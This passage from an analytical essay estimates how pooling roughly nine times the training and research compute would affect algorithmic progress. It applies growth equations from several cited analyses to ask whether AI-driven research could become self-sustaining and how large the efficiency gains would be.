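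A more serious exception would arise if a model could do AI research unaided only when its training run exceeded a certain size. Below that threshold, human researchers drive progress, which may be steady or slowing. A pooled training run could cross the threshold and start the loop, and progress would then explode if the conditions for an explosion held. But the threshold would have to be too high for the leading developer to reach with its own chips, yet low enough for the pool to reach. Even then, at the recent pace of progress, the developer would probably cross it within a year without the pool.

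There may be no single threshold for self-sustaining progress, since AI can take over research one task at a time. A ninefold larger training run is expected to make AI's time horizon 2.7 times as long, which in Tadepalli's model would cut the share of research left to humans by almost three-quarters. This could speed up research considerably, but the jump would happen only once and wouldn't raise the efficiency returns, which are more likely to be the obstacle.

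Self-sustaining progress on a fixed pool of compute is harder because algorithms depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic quality exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing. Nine times the compute would raise the highest possible capability 81-fold, but there would still be a limit. They add that the continued growth of compute may be why researchers found algorithms that need scale. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers might look for methods that made better use of them.

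### The gain from nine times the research compute

If progress doesn't become self-sustaining, pooling would still leave algorithms better than they would otherwise have been. Whitfill and colleagues provide the figures for a rough estimate. In the version of the growth equation that they use to forecast time horizons, experimental compute is the only input to research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, the quality of algorithms is proportional to E^(λ/β), where E is experimental compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, nine times the compute would eventually make algorithms about 8 times (9^0.95) as efficient as they would have been without pooling.

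If progress also depends on human researchers, the gain is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues quote a weight of 0.67 for labour from an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which leaves 0.33 for compute. Nine times the compute with the same staff would make algorithms about twice as efficient (9^(0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 2). Tadepalli cites the same analysis but gives the weight of about two-thirds to compute, which would make the gain about fourfold.

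Algorithms usually improve threefold a year. At that rate, they improve twofold in about eight months, fourfold in 15 and eightfold in 23. The gain from pooling would also take time to build up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress takes months to get halfway to its new path.

If OpenAI also shut down its products, which take about half its compute, and used the entire pool for research, its research compute would grow about 18-fold instead of ninefold. The long-run gain would then be about 2.5-fold if labour has a weight of 0.67, and about 16-fold if compute is the only input.

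AI researchers would make the gain larger, because each improvement in the algorithms would increase their number. If labour has a weight of 0.67 and λ/β is 0.95, each 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.64 per cent in the next round, so each round adds less than the one before. The total improvement, measured in powers of ten, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times the original. If AI did nearly all the research and the pool provided nine times the compute for both experiments and AI researchers, the direct eightfold gain would eventually grow to about 300-fold, though most of that would take years.
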